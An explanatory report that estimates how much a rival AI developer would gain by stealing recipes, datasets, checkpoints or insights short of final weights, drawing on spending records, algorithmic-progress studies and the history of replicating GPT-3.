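# What an adversary gains by stealing parts of an AI system short of its final weights

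## What can be stolen besides the final weights, and how the gain is measured

In AI security, partial theft means taking any artifact of a developer's work other than the complete final weights of a model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them all can run it. Producing them takes months, and the developer also accumulates training data, code, settings, earlier versions of the model, records of experiments, and research findings that sometimes fit in a sentence. This material is stored on the developer's servers or known to its employees. A rival with a customer account can also collect the model's outputs in bulk through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. Any of this may help the rival build a comparable system sooner or more cheaply. Developers cannot guard all of it as tightly as a single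 file of weights without blocking much of the everyday sharing that research depends on, so they need some idea of what each item would be worth to a thief.

### How developers make a model, and what each stage leaves behind

Leading companies keep most of their methods private. One of the fullest public accounts of how a model is built comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that published its Olmo 3 models with their datasets, code, intermediate versions and training logs. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and is well short of the frontier (the most capable models of the day), but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of steps that commercial developers broadly share.

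Researchers start with experiments in which they train many small models, vary their choices and keep what helps. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to its large model. The research institute Epoch AI examined three companies and found that the final training run, which produces the released model, took only a small share of their research spending on computing. The experiments leave behind logs, hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as learning rate and batch size) and algorithmic insights.

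*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US policy research organisation RAND, defines insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It groups them by whether they apply up to and during the main training (an architecture, a way of cleaning data), after it (a method of reinforcement learning), or when the finished model runs (a cheaper way of serving it, a better way of prompting it). Insights range in size from a prompting trick that can be explained in a few sentences to a complete training pipeline that may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

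Developers build the training data alongside the experiments. For Olmo 3, they collected and cleaned about 9 trillion tokens (word fragments), then selected and weighted a mix of about 6 trillion for the first phase of training. A thief could take the text, the code that filters it and removes duplicates, or just the proportions of the mix.

Pretraining then teaches the model to predict text. The 32-billion-weight model went through 5.5 trillion tokens, then 100 billion richer in mathematics, code and worked questions, then another 100 billion that included many long documents. During pretraining, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment. The last checkpoint is the base model.

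Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent. The Olmo team trained its reasoning model first on example answers, many with long reasoning traces (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer), then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. A set of such tasks with an automatic grader is a reinforcement-learning environment, and a thief can copy it like any other file. Once the model is in service, its outputs become an artifact too, because a rival can use them for distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Many providers hide or summarise reasoning traces, which leaves a rival less to train on.

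The training recipe is the full set of choices needed to repeat a run: architecture, data mixture, hyperparameters, schedule and code. It is seldom kept in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a recipe can exist simultaneously in code, internal documents and its developers' heads, and a thief can target any of these.

### Four measures of a thief's gain

The simplest measure is the capability a thief can use immediately, without further training. Final weights score highest. RAND's study on securing model weights (2024) listed only two things a holder needs to use them: computing power, then estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. A base model scores lower because it continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Datasets and logs score zero on this measure.

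A second measure is the compute multiplier, the factor by which a technique reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a multiplier of 2, which cuts the cost of training a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks from $10 million to $5 million, and one that solves 60% from $100 million to $50 million. He says frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. If the gains multiply together, five multipliers of 1.2 give a total of roughly 2.5, which is a reason to think a whole codebase could be worth more than the best single idea in it.

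The money a thief saves depends on the size of the training run they plan as well as on the artifact. A multiplier of 2 saves $50 million for a rival planning a $100 million run and $500,000 for one planning a $1 million run. The rival's spending may not fall, though, because, as Amodei observes, companies tend to use efficiency gains to train a smarter model for the same budget.

The last measure is the number of months the theft cuts from replication time, which is how long a given rival needs to match a model's capability.

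These measures can rank the same artifacts differently. Final weights give full capability at once, but their multiplier for the thief's next model is about 1, apart from any design choices the thief can read off them. A one-sentence insight about training gives no immediate capability but may halve the cost of every later run. A theft can also save money but little time. The Olmo 3 records show that at one stage of post-training the team tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs (the processors used for training) for 36 hours. A thief who already knew the best rate could skip three of the four runs, saving about 27,600 GPU-hours, or some $55,000 at the $2 an hour the team uses in its own cost estimate. This would save hardly any time, because the team ran all four in parallel.

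### Replication time as a sum of stages

A rival that wants to match a model has to find a recipe that works, assemble the data, get its infrastructure running (the cluster and the software that keeps thousands of processors busy), carry out the final run, and post-train the result. As a first approximation:

replication time = search + data + infrastructure + final run + post-training

Here "final run" covers only pretraining, so that post-training can have its own term. The table applies the sum to a hypothetical rival, and all its numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

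| Months needed for | No theft | Stolen recipe | Stolen dataset | Stolen base-model checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a recipe | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Data | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Final run | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Post-training | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 15 | 6 |

The stolen recipe cuts the search from eight months to two. Some search remains because the rival has to adapt the recipe to its own machines and check that it works there. The recipe also takes a month off post-training. The dataset removes the data term and shortens the search slightly, since the data mix reveals some of the developer's choices. With the checkpoint, the rival skips pretraining and needs only the data, search and infrastructure for post-training. A checkpoint from halfway through pretraining would help much less, because finishing the run takes suitable data and working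 code.

Savings can overlap. Stealing the recipe alone saves seven months and stealing the dataset alone saves five, but stealing both saves eleven rather than twelve, because both contain the mix. Savings also depend on the order of work. If the rival gathers data while it searches for a recipe, the two stages together take eight months, and the total without theft falls to 16. Stealing the dataset then saves one month instead of five, and stealing the recipe saves five instead of seven. Anything off the critical path can be expensive to make and still save a thief almost no time.

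A rival that holds the recipe, the data and tested code, but no checkpoint, can bring the first three terms close to zero but must still carry out the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that even if companies behind the frontier knew at once how to reproduce a new model's innovations, they would still have to launch a training run of perhaps three months, while the leaders moved further ahead. Ettinger and colleagues, who already had a recipe and used a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, took about 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and its two follow-on phases, and about nine to post-training. The count includes crashes and restarts but no substantial new research, so someone who had stolen the entire project except its checkpoints would have needed about as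 long on the same hardware.

How high this floor lies depends on the thief. The length of a run is roughly

run time = C / (m × S)

where C is the computation the run would need with the rival's existing methods, m is the compute multiplier of any better technique it has acquired, and S is the speed of its cluster. A stolen insight with a multiplier of 2 halves the run. Having a third of the chips triples it. Give the imaginary rival a third of the chips, leave the other terms alone, and its final run takes nine months. The recipe still saves seven months, now out of 26, but the base-model checkpoint saves 20. A checkpoint is therefore worth most, in months, to the rival with the least computing power, provided it has enough to post-train and run the model.

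Epoch AI estimates that the time developers spend training their largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold each year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer that started later would have better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

### What the thief could have had anyway

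The no-theft column is the hardest to fill in because it has to describe what the rival would really have done without the theft, including reading papers, hiring people, buying data, downloading free models and waiting. A stolen artifact is worth only its advantage over what the thief could soon have found, bought or read in public. Suppose that two months after the imaginary theft, another laboratory publishes an equally good recipe. A rival that stole nothing waits those two months, spends two more adapting the recipe, and finishes in 15 months, so the theft saved two months instead of the seven it seemed to save.

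Stealing training data often gains an adversary little. RAND notes that developers frequently scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and a rival can do the same. For models like GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* puts the cost of producing the raw dataset at about $660,000, and the cost of computing for the whole project at about 31 times that. An adversary would gain more from private records of how customers use a model, or from a costly set of reinforcement-learning environments.

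The gain from stealing weights or checkpoints is measured against the models anyone can download. The most capable open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A thief who takes a model five months behind the frontier may therefore gain little over a free one. The lag varies by skill, though. It was six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so stolen weights keep their value longer to someone who wants them for hacking.

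The gain from stealing an insight depends on how soon others would have the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this shelf life, and they distinguish the time until something better supersedes a technique from the time until another party discovers it independently. Estimates of the time to independent discovery are rough. Rethink Priorities guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to either match GPT-3's capabilities or discover the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

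In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris makes a more recent and shorter guess, that a job at a frontier company would be as useful to him as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months into the future. He is a well-connected safety researcher who already hears many industry rumours, and he was judging usefulness for safety work, where he ranks secrets about algorithms and architecture lowest. A rival laboratory would want those secrets, so the figure may well be too low for it. Shlegeris also thinks that open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation. If so, the four-month gap in capability understates how far behind they are in know-how, and a stolen recipe could be worth more to them than the gap suggests.

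### Value that a thief can deploy and value that helps build later models

The sum covers only the months to a single model, so it leaves out an insight's value for later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the immediate, deployable capability that comes with stolen weights from the "generative advantage" of a stolen insight, which a thief can adapt to its own systems and apply to several generations of models. They therefore argue that certain insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary that learned the core technique before its publication could have made every later language model it trained much more useful, though the technique alone would not have given it a model to run.

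The advantage depends on the thief's resources. Using a stolen training recipe takes substantial computing power, data and skilled engineers, so a criminal group with a few rented servers would gain far more from the weights. Such a group could still sell the recipe to a better-equipped buyer, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so its lack of resources does little to protect the developer. Their argument is qualitative, and they do not estimate the loss from any particular theft. The advantage also shrinks once competitors rediscover the technique. If they do so within six months, the thief may benefit for only one generation of models.

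## What spending records and model statistics say know-how is worth

A stolen recipe lets a rival skip experiments but not the final training run, so comparing what developers spend on each is one way to estimate what know-how is worth.

### How much of the budget goes to final runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share of spending on research and development (R&D) computing at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively in 12-month periods that ended in 2025.

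All three shares are estimates. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors in September 2024. These put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research costs spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI guessed two years, which would mean OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the final-run spending. Epoch AI assumed it was trained on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give roughly $390 million, out of about $480 million for all the released models. The run would have cost $130 million with all three numbers at the bottom of their ranges, and $1.2 billion, nearly a quarter of the R&D budget, with all three at the top. The 10% figure is therefore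 accurate to within a factor of about two.

For the two Chinese companies the total is firmer, because it comes from their listing documents. Denain and Wu had to estimate the final runs. They took the models that each company released over a year, starting one quarter after the spending period began, and converted the training computation into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

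FLOP means floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training, and utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu varied utilisation and price across 50,000 simulated draws. For reinforcement learning, their text gives a utilisation range of 5–20%, but their appendix gives 1–10%, which would make those runs more expensive.

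MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research done for Hailuo.

As a rough check, OpenAI's accounts show total R&D spending of $7.81 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot. That total could include $5 billion of computing, leaving about $2.8 billion for everything else, presumably including salaries and data. A thief with good know-how would also save some of that $2.8 billion, but the shares do not include this saving.

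Newer figures give R&D totals but not the share that went to final training runs. OpenAI's R&D spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's R&D computing for that year at $4.1 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between R&D and serving customers, but it still cites the 2024 estimate for the final runs' share.

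### What a thief would save

Suppose a developer spends 100 units on R&D computing and 10 of them go to the final run. A thief with a perfect recipe pays 10. A thief who has to repeat half the experiments pays 10 plus half of 90, or 55. In general,

thief's cost = f + r × (1 − f)

where f is the final run's share and r is the fraction of the experiments that the thief must repeat.

| Experiments the thief must repeat | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
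|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 23 | 12 |
| A quarter | 32 | 42 | 34 |
| Half | 55 | 61 | 56 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the stolen recipe is perfect, the thief's saving depends a good deal on whether the final run takes 10% or 23% of the budget. That difference hardly matters once the thief has to repeat half the experiments. The saving then depends mainly on r, the share of experiments repeated, which spending records don't show.

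These shares also do not show that the other 90 units went to the recipe. Denain and Wu include synthetic data generation, basic research and models that the company never released in those units. Some of that money went towards later models, and a thief who wants the generated data must steal it too or pay to make it again. But a recipe also draws on experiments from earlier years, so a rival starting from very little might save more than one year's budget. The shares also measure money rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, and someone who already knew what worked would avoid part of that waste.

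Spending by MiniMax and Z.ai provides some counter-evidence. A company behind the frontier can read papers, hear rumours, study a leader's model from outside and train on its outputs. If these methods replaced experiments, followers should put a larger share of their computing into final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but only if Hailuo is included, and Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it consists of three data points with wide error bars.

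In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI draws a firmer conclusion from the same figures, taking them as a sign that borrowed knowledge does not remove the need to experiment. It doubts that copied innovations could make up for a tenfold gap in computing. The gap in 2025 between Anthropic and the two Chinese companies combined was larger than that. Epoch AI also cites a finding from the economics of innovation that a company's market value grows by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%. It notes that leaders learn from followers too, particularly from those that publish their models.

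That last objection does not apply to theft, since a stolen codebase benefits only one side. Theft can also yield the exact settings and the record of failures, which papers and rumours mostly leave out. MiniMax and Z.ai may still be experimenting because they can learn too little legitimately.

The share of R&D computing spending that goes to final runs is also a poor measure of how much a follower saves. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D computing other than final runs, compared with about $190 million at Z.ai and $110 million at MiniMax. A follower that skips half of the leader's experiments can spend the savings on new ones, and its final-run share will then be the same as if it had saved nothing.

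### What a month of secrets is worth

Another approach starts from how fast techniques improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to pretrain a language model to a given performance fell about threefold a year. If a theft puts a rival t months ahead of what it would otherwise have known, and techniques improve by a factor of g each year, the rival gains a compute multiplier of

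m = g^(t/12)

With g = 3, one month of secrets is worth about 10% more effective compute, and six months about 1.7 times as much.

These gains are modest compared with the growth in computing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 14% a month. A month of secrets is therefore worth about three weeks of that growth. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need secrets some 25 months ahead of its own knowledge to make up for the gap in compute.

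The threefold rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by one of the researchers behind the estimate, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The statistical model also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which the reviewer calls clearly false. He accepts that this could be a devastating flaw, since a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower. The assumption is a particular problem for valuing theft, because if it were true, no laboratory would have anything worth stealing from another. The conversion above uses the average progress of the whole field to stand in for the gap between one developer and one rival, which nobody has measured directly.

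Newer estimates vary widely. The review's best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given capability level and finds that it halves every two months. At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments and published estimates to reconstruct a rate of 2.1-fold a year for 2012–2023. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public methods from 2019 to 2025 and measured 1.57-fold a year.

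| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | One month ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and datasets, small models | 1.57× | 4% | 1.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining techniques, partly extrapolated | 2.1× | 6% | 1.4× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, from published models | 3× | 10% | 1.7× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 21% | 3.2× |
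| MIRI | Catching up to a level already reached | 60× | 41% | 7.7× |

The higher figures are less relevant to theft than they look. A developer that is catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models, and estimates usually leave out the compute used to make those models. Part of the 60-fold rate is therefore available to any paying customer. Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold a year, but for the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the well-known figures of three or four times a year match only by accident because they describe different things. For a rival that can already buy access to frontier models, a reasonable estimate from this evidence is 5% to 20% a month.

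Progress is also less even than an average rate suggests. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes account for 88% of the gain over the whole period, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first was the move from an older architecture, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), to the Transformer, which current language models use. The second was the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, which led developers to spend more of their compute on data and less on model size. Most other changes contributed less than a factor of 1.5. A thief would therefore have gained far more by breaking in shortly before the Transformer or Chinchilla paper appeared than in an ordinary month.

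### Whether the gain depends on the thief's scale

Gundlach and colleagues have evidence against the formula's use of the same multiplier for every thief. They began with a small Transformer and swapped out its components one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a factor of 7.9. With generous allowances for changes they could not test, the total stayed below 100, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000 for 2012–2023.

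To explain the difference, they trained Transformers and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy accuracy target to 29 at a harder one. If the trend continues to the largest budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, switching to the Transformer would contribute a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else only 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress may come to a factor of only 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

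On this account, the same stolen technique can be worth far more to a state-backed laboratory with a large cluster than to a small company. However, the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, as Epoch AI notes, so the result extrapolates the measured trend over about five orders of magnitude. Other techniques showed no such dependence on scale. The advantage of a modern Transformer over one with early components stayed about the same across the sizes tested.

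Scale dependence also gives poorer rivals a reason to steal. A technique that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable in small ones, and other techniques look good in small tests but fail at scale. A company that cannot afford the large test would gain from knowing its result. A compute multiplier for the technique does not capture the value of that knowledge.

The same experiments help estimate how much more a thief gains from a whole codebase than from its best idea. Gundlach and colleagues observed a gain of 7.9 times when they combined the changes, while multiplying the separately measured gains predicts 21.7 times. If gains shrink by the same proportion on a log scale elsewhere, five techniques that each give a factor of 1.2 would together give about 1.8 instead of 2.5.

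Patel and Han found a similar shortfall. They combined seven model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public datasets from the same years, and trained small models using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data was worth a factor of 12.0 over the period and better model recipes a factor of 3.7, judging by the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The product of these factors is 44, but the joint gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the period. A thief who takes both the data and the recipe therefore gains less than the two separate factors multiplied together.

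The result also qualifies the previous section's low estimate of the value of training data. Most of these datasets draw on the same public scrape of the web, and the improvement came from extracting and filtering the text more carefully. Raw text is easy to get, but the filters and the finished selection can be worth more than several years of architectural tweaks, at least for small models. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful filtering, since they have room to learn from mediocre text and need a great deal of it. They also warn against taking the factor of 3.7 as the full value of model research. Much of that work keeps very large runs from failing numerically or running out of memory. Such know-how makes little difference in a small experiment, but a thief with a large new cluster might need it most.

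### The "secret sauce" regression

These studies follow techniques over time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compare developers with each other, which is closer to a thief's question. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them with open weights, and modelled their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects:

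ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. δ is the same for all models released in the same period and captures progress shared across the field. ν is the same for all models from one developer and captures that developer's proprietary advantage, or "secret sauce". ε is the remaining variation specific to each model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%.

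The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Any other effect can be converted into compute the same way, so a developer with an advantage of ν performs as if it had multiplied its compute by 10^(ν/β). Relative to a baseline group of small developers, Microsoft's ν of 1.41 is equivalent to about 60 times the compute, and DeepSeek's ν of 0.28 to 2.3 times. Nvidia has the largest multiple, at 61. Progress that all developers shared over the period was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute.

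Models from the same company also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as reasons. A thief would therefore need to pick the right model's recipe as well as the right company. But some of the spread must be noise or training aimed at the test, which theft would not transfer.

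Compute accounts for most of the best models' scores. Mertens and colleagues attribute to it 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Their summary figure of 80–90% is based on these two results. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

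Know-how matters more below the frontier. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% took 10²³·¹ FLOP to train at the start of the period and 10²¹·⁴ at the end, a 50-fold reduction. Developers' proprietary advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction, which approaches 8,000-fold if small developers are included.

This suggests that stolen know-how helps a rival more below the frontier than at it. Training compute for the best models rose nearly 5,000-fold in the data, so even a 61-fold advantage in efficiency would have covered less than half that increase on a logarithmic scale. A rival with few chips would still lack the chips to reach the frontier, even if it stole everything its target knew. If it wanted only a modest capability, the same knowledge could let it train a model for a small fraction of the original cost.

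### How well that inference holds up

The frontier result relies on the compute figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP and acknowledge that such figures are highly uncertain. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the cluster that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated OpenAI's spending. About 63,000 H100s running for 122 days at 35% utilisation would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, a seventeenth of the estimate. Even 100,000 chips running at their standard peak speed for 165 days would perform only about a third of it.

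With the lower number and the same slope, compute's contribution to the gain since Llama 2 falls from 2.9 to about 1.9, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Compute would still account for about three-quarters of the improvement. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any of the outside estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the top model, compute remained the largest contributor.

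The developer effects are less certain. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose secrets a thief might most want, are statistically indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI's central estimate is a factor of about 10, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to nearly 80.

The effects also persist among large models. When Mertens and colleagues restricted the sample to the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute, xAI and Meta differed by a factor of about 50, close to the headline figure for the full sample. Nvidia, which ranked first in the full sample, ranked last in this one. The exact numbers are unreliable with so few models, but they do not support the idea that know-how stops mattering once models become large.

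"Secret sauce" also covers things that a thief could not steal together. Mertens and colleagues include fine-tuning methods, good datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence in the term. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, relied heavily on synthetic data, and their training totals exclude the compute behind the models that generated it. Copying that advantage requires the synthetic data or access to a comparable teacher model, while engineering skill resides largely in the staff.

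The frontier share also depends on which developers are compared. Compute explains most of the difference between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 because the two differ so much in compute, but the leading laboratories are closer together. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, the best equipped of five large US developers, had about 2.8 times the total computing capacity of SpaceXAI, the least equipped, on Epoch AI's median estimates. At the threefold annual rate, about 11 months of secrets would offset that gap. Stolen know-how could therefore decide who leads among near-peers, while MiniMax or Z.ai would remain far behind on compute.

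The data are also old for this purpose, ending in March 2025, and they exclude reasoning models because the researchers could not count the compute those models use while reasoning. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier on its index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. Better methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, brought much of that acceleration, and rivals reproduced the basic approach within months. A thief who had obtained that approach before the first reasoning models were released would have gained a good deal, even at the frontier.

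The results also vary by test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was 73–75%, and the spread between models from the same developer was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. A rival that cares about one skill may therefore gain much more from know-how than the MMLU-Pro figures suggest.

Free models make stolen know-how less valuable below the frontier. Anyone can now download a model far better than the ones in the 50-fold comparison, so a thief who only wants to run such a model doesn't need the recipe. The savings matter to a rival that wants to train its own model, perhaps because it needs a small one that runs on cheap hardware or wants to control the training from the start.

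## How long past replications took and what held them up

Replications done without theft show how long rivals take on their own, and what slowed them down suggests which stolen artifacts would have helped.

### Two years to replicate GPT-3

The most thorough case study is by Ben Cottier, who traced for Rethink Priorities how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed. GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI announced in May 2020. OpenAI kept the weights and training software private but published a paper describing its methods, so rivals could read much of what a thief would now have to steal.

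DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after publication. Cottier counts a model as a replication if it has the same architecture and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. The only other explicit attempt that he knew of was by EleutherAI, an independent research collective. Using computing power donated by a cloud company, EleutherAI produced a model with 20 billion weights, short of GPT-3's 175 billion.

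| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The estimates are rough, and the 90% range for GPT-3's total cost runs from $15 million to $130 million. Still, Meta probably paid a small fraction of what OpenAI did, and much of the saving came from waiting. Meta's Nvidia chips were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used two years earlier. A rival that stole OpenAI's complete recipe in 2020 would have had to pay 2020 prices for the final training run.

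Meta also had to experiment, even though it had the paper. It spent about 2.5 times as much on other computing as on the final run, compared with 3.1 times for OpenAI. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that these ratios differ, so they don't show whether the paper saved Meta much trial and error.

The work itself took up little of the 23 months. Meta's project took 78 days from its start to a trained model, 33 of them for the training run, and the paper followed four months later. Meta therefore began about 16 months into the period. If Meta had started on the same day but with OpenAI's code, data and logs, it could have saved at most the 45 days of preparation, plus any time it lost to mistakes during the run.

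### Why computing power came first and insights last

Cottier concluded that access to computing power was the main obstacle for developers trying to build a model like GPT-3. He estimated that computing for an average project of this kind cost 16 times as much as labour and 31 times as much as the raw dataset. The labour figure covers salaries but not the cost of finding people who can train a large model, and he ranked the shortage of such people as the second-biggest obstacle.

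He also estimated how far money could make up for a lack of skill. With a total computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team could afford more failed runs and less efficient training, and four people with two years of combined full-time experience would have been enough. Stolen code and logs might supply part of the missing skill, since a thief who knows which settings crash a run can avoid them. But the $2 million project also relied on direct access to a large cluster, which a thief can't copy.

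Datasets and algorithmic insights were minor obstacles in Cottier's cases because data was cheap compared with computing and talent, and most of the insights became public. His ranking therefore covers the obstacles that remained after rivals had read the papers. It does not show how long they would have needed if OpenAI had kept its methods secret, which is the more relevant case for theft today. Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would publish less about their language models, as leading companies now do. Rivals might now need months of experiments to find the kind of insight they could have read in a paper in 2020.

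His cases also came from public records, and he left out espionage and staff leaks because they did not seem to have played a part. Only one explicit replication succeeded, so the 23 months may reflect Meta's priorities as much as the difficulty of the task.

### The diffusion cascade

Other developers published substitutes for some of what OpenAI had withheld, so rivals did not have to rebuild all of it. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. It starts when one developer has a closed model that nobody else fully knows how to make. Others then release datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of their methods, which fill the gaps one by one until someone can build a comparable model.

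Software for training across many chips is the clearest example. OpenAI did not release or explain the software behind GPT-3. Nvidia had already published Megatron-LM, the code for an 8-billion-weight model based largely on OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. In 2021, Nvidia researchers and their collaborators extended the code to much larger models. Meta used it for OPT-175B. EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and BigScience, the collaboration that built the open model BLOOM, also used the code. An EleutherAI developer found it frustrating to work with but very fast.

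Cottier ranked such tools third among the factors that sped up replication, behind publicity about GPT-3's abilities and donated computing power. The tools made the engineering easier, but most of the computing cost remained.

A cascade can make a theft more or less valuable. A thief who publishes a stolen training codebase helps every other follower, including those who could never have broken in. But a cascade also makes code that a thief keeps private lose its value sooner. Developers have less control over a cascade than over their own secrets, because others can fill the gaps they leave, as Nvidia did with OpenAI. Cottier suggested limiting the spread of supporting artifacts as well as weights and insights, and recommended that developers avoid releasing large new datasets.

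### Knowing that something works

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had not appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably models improve as they grow. He guessed that learning of GPT-3 sped up their work by about six months, but could not separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and any inside knowledge. A DeepMind researcher told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that it added an "organizational push".

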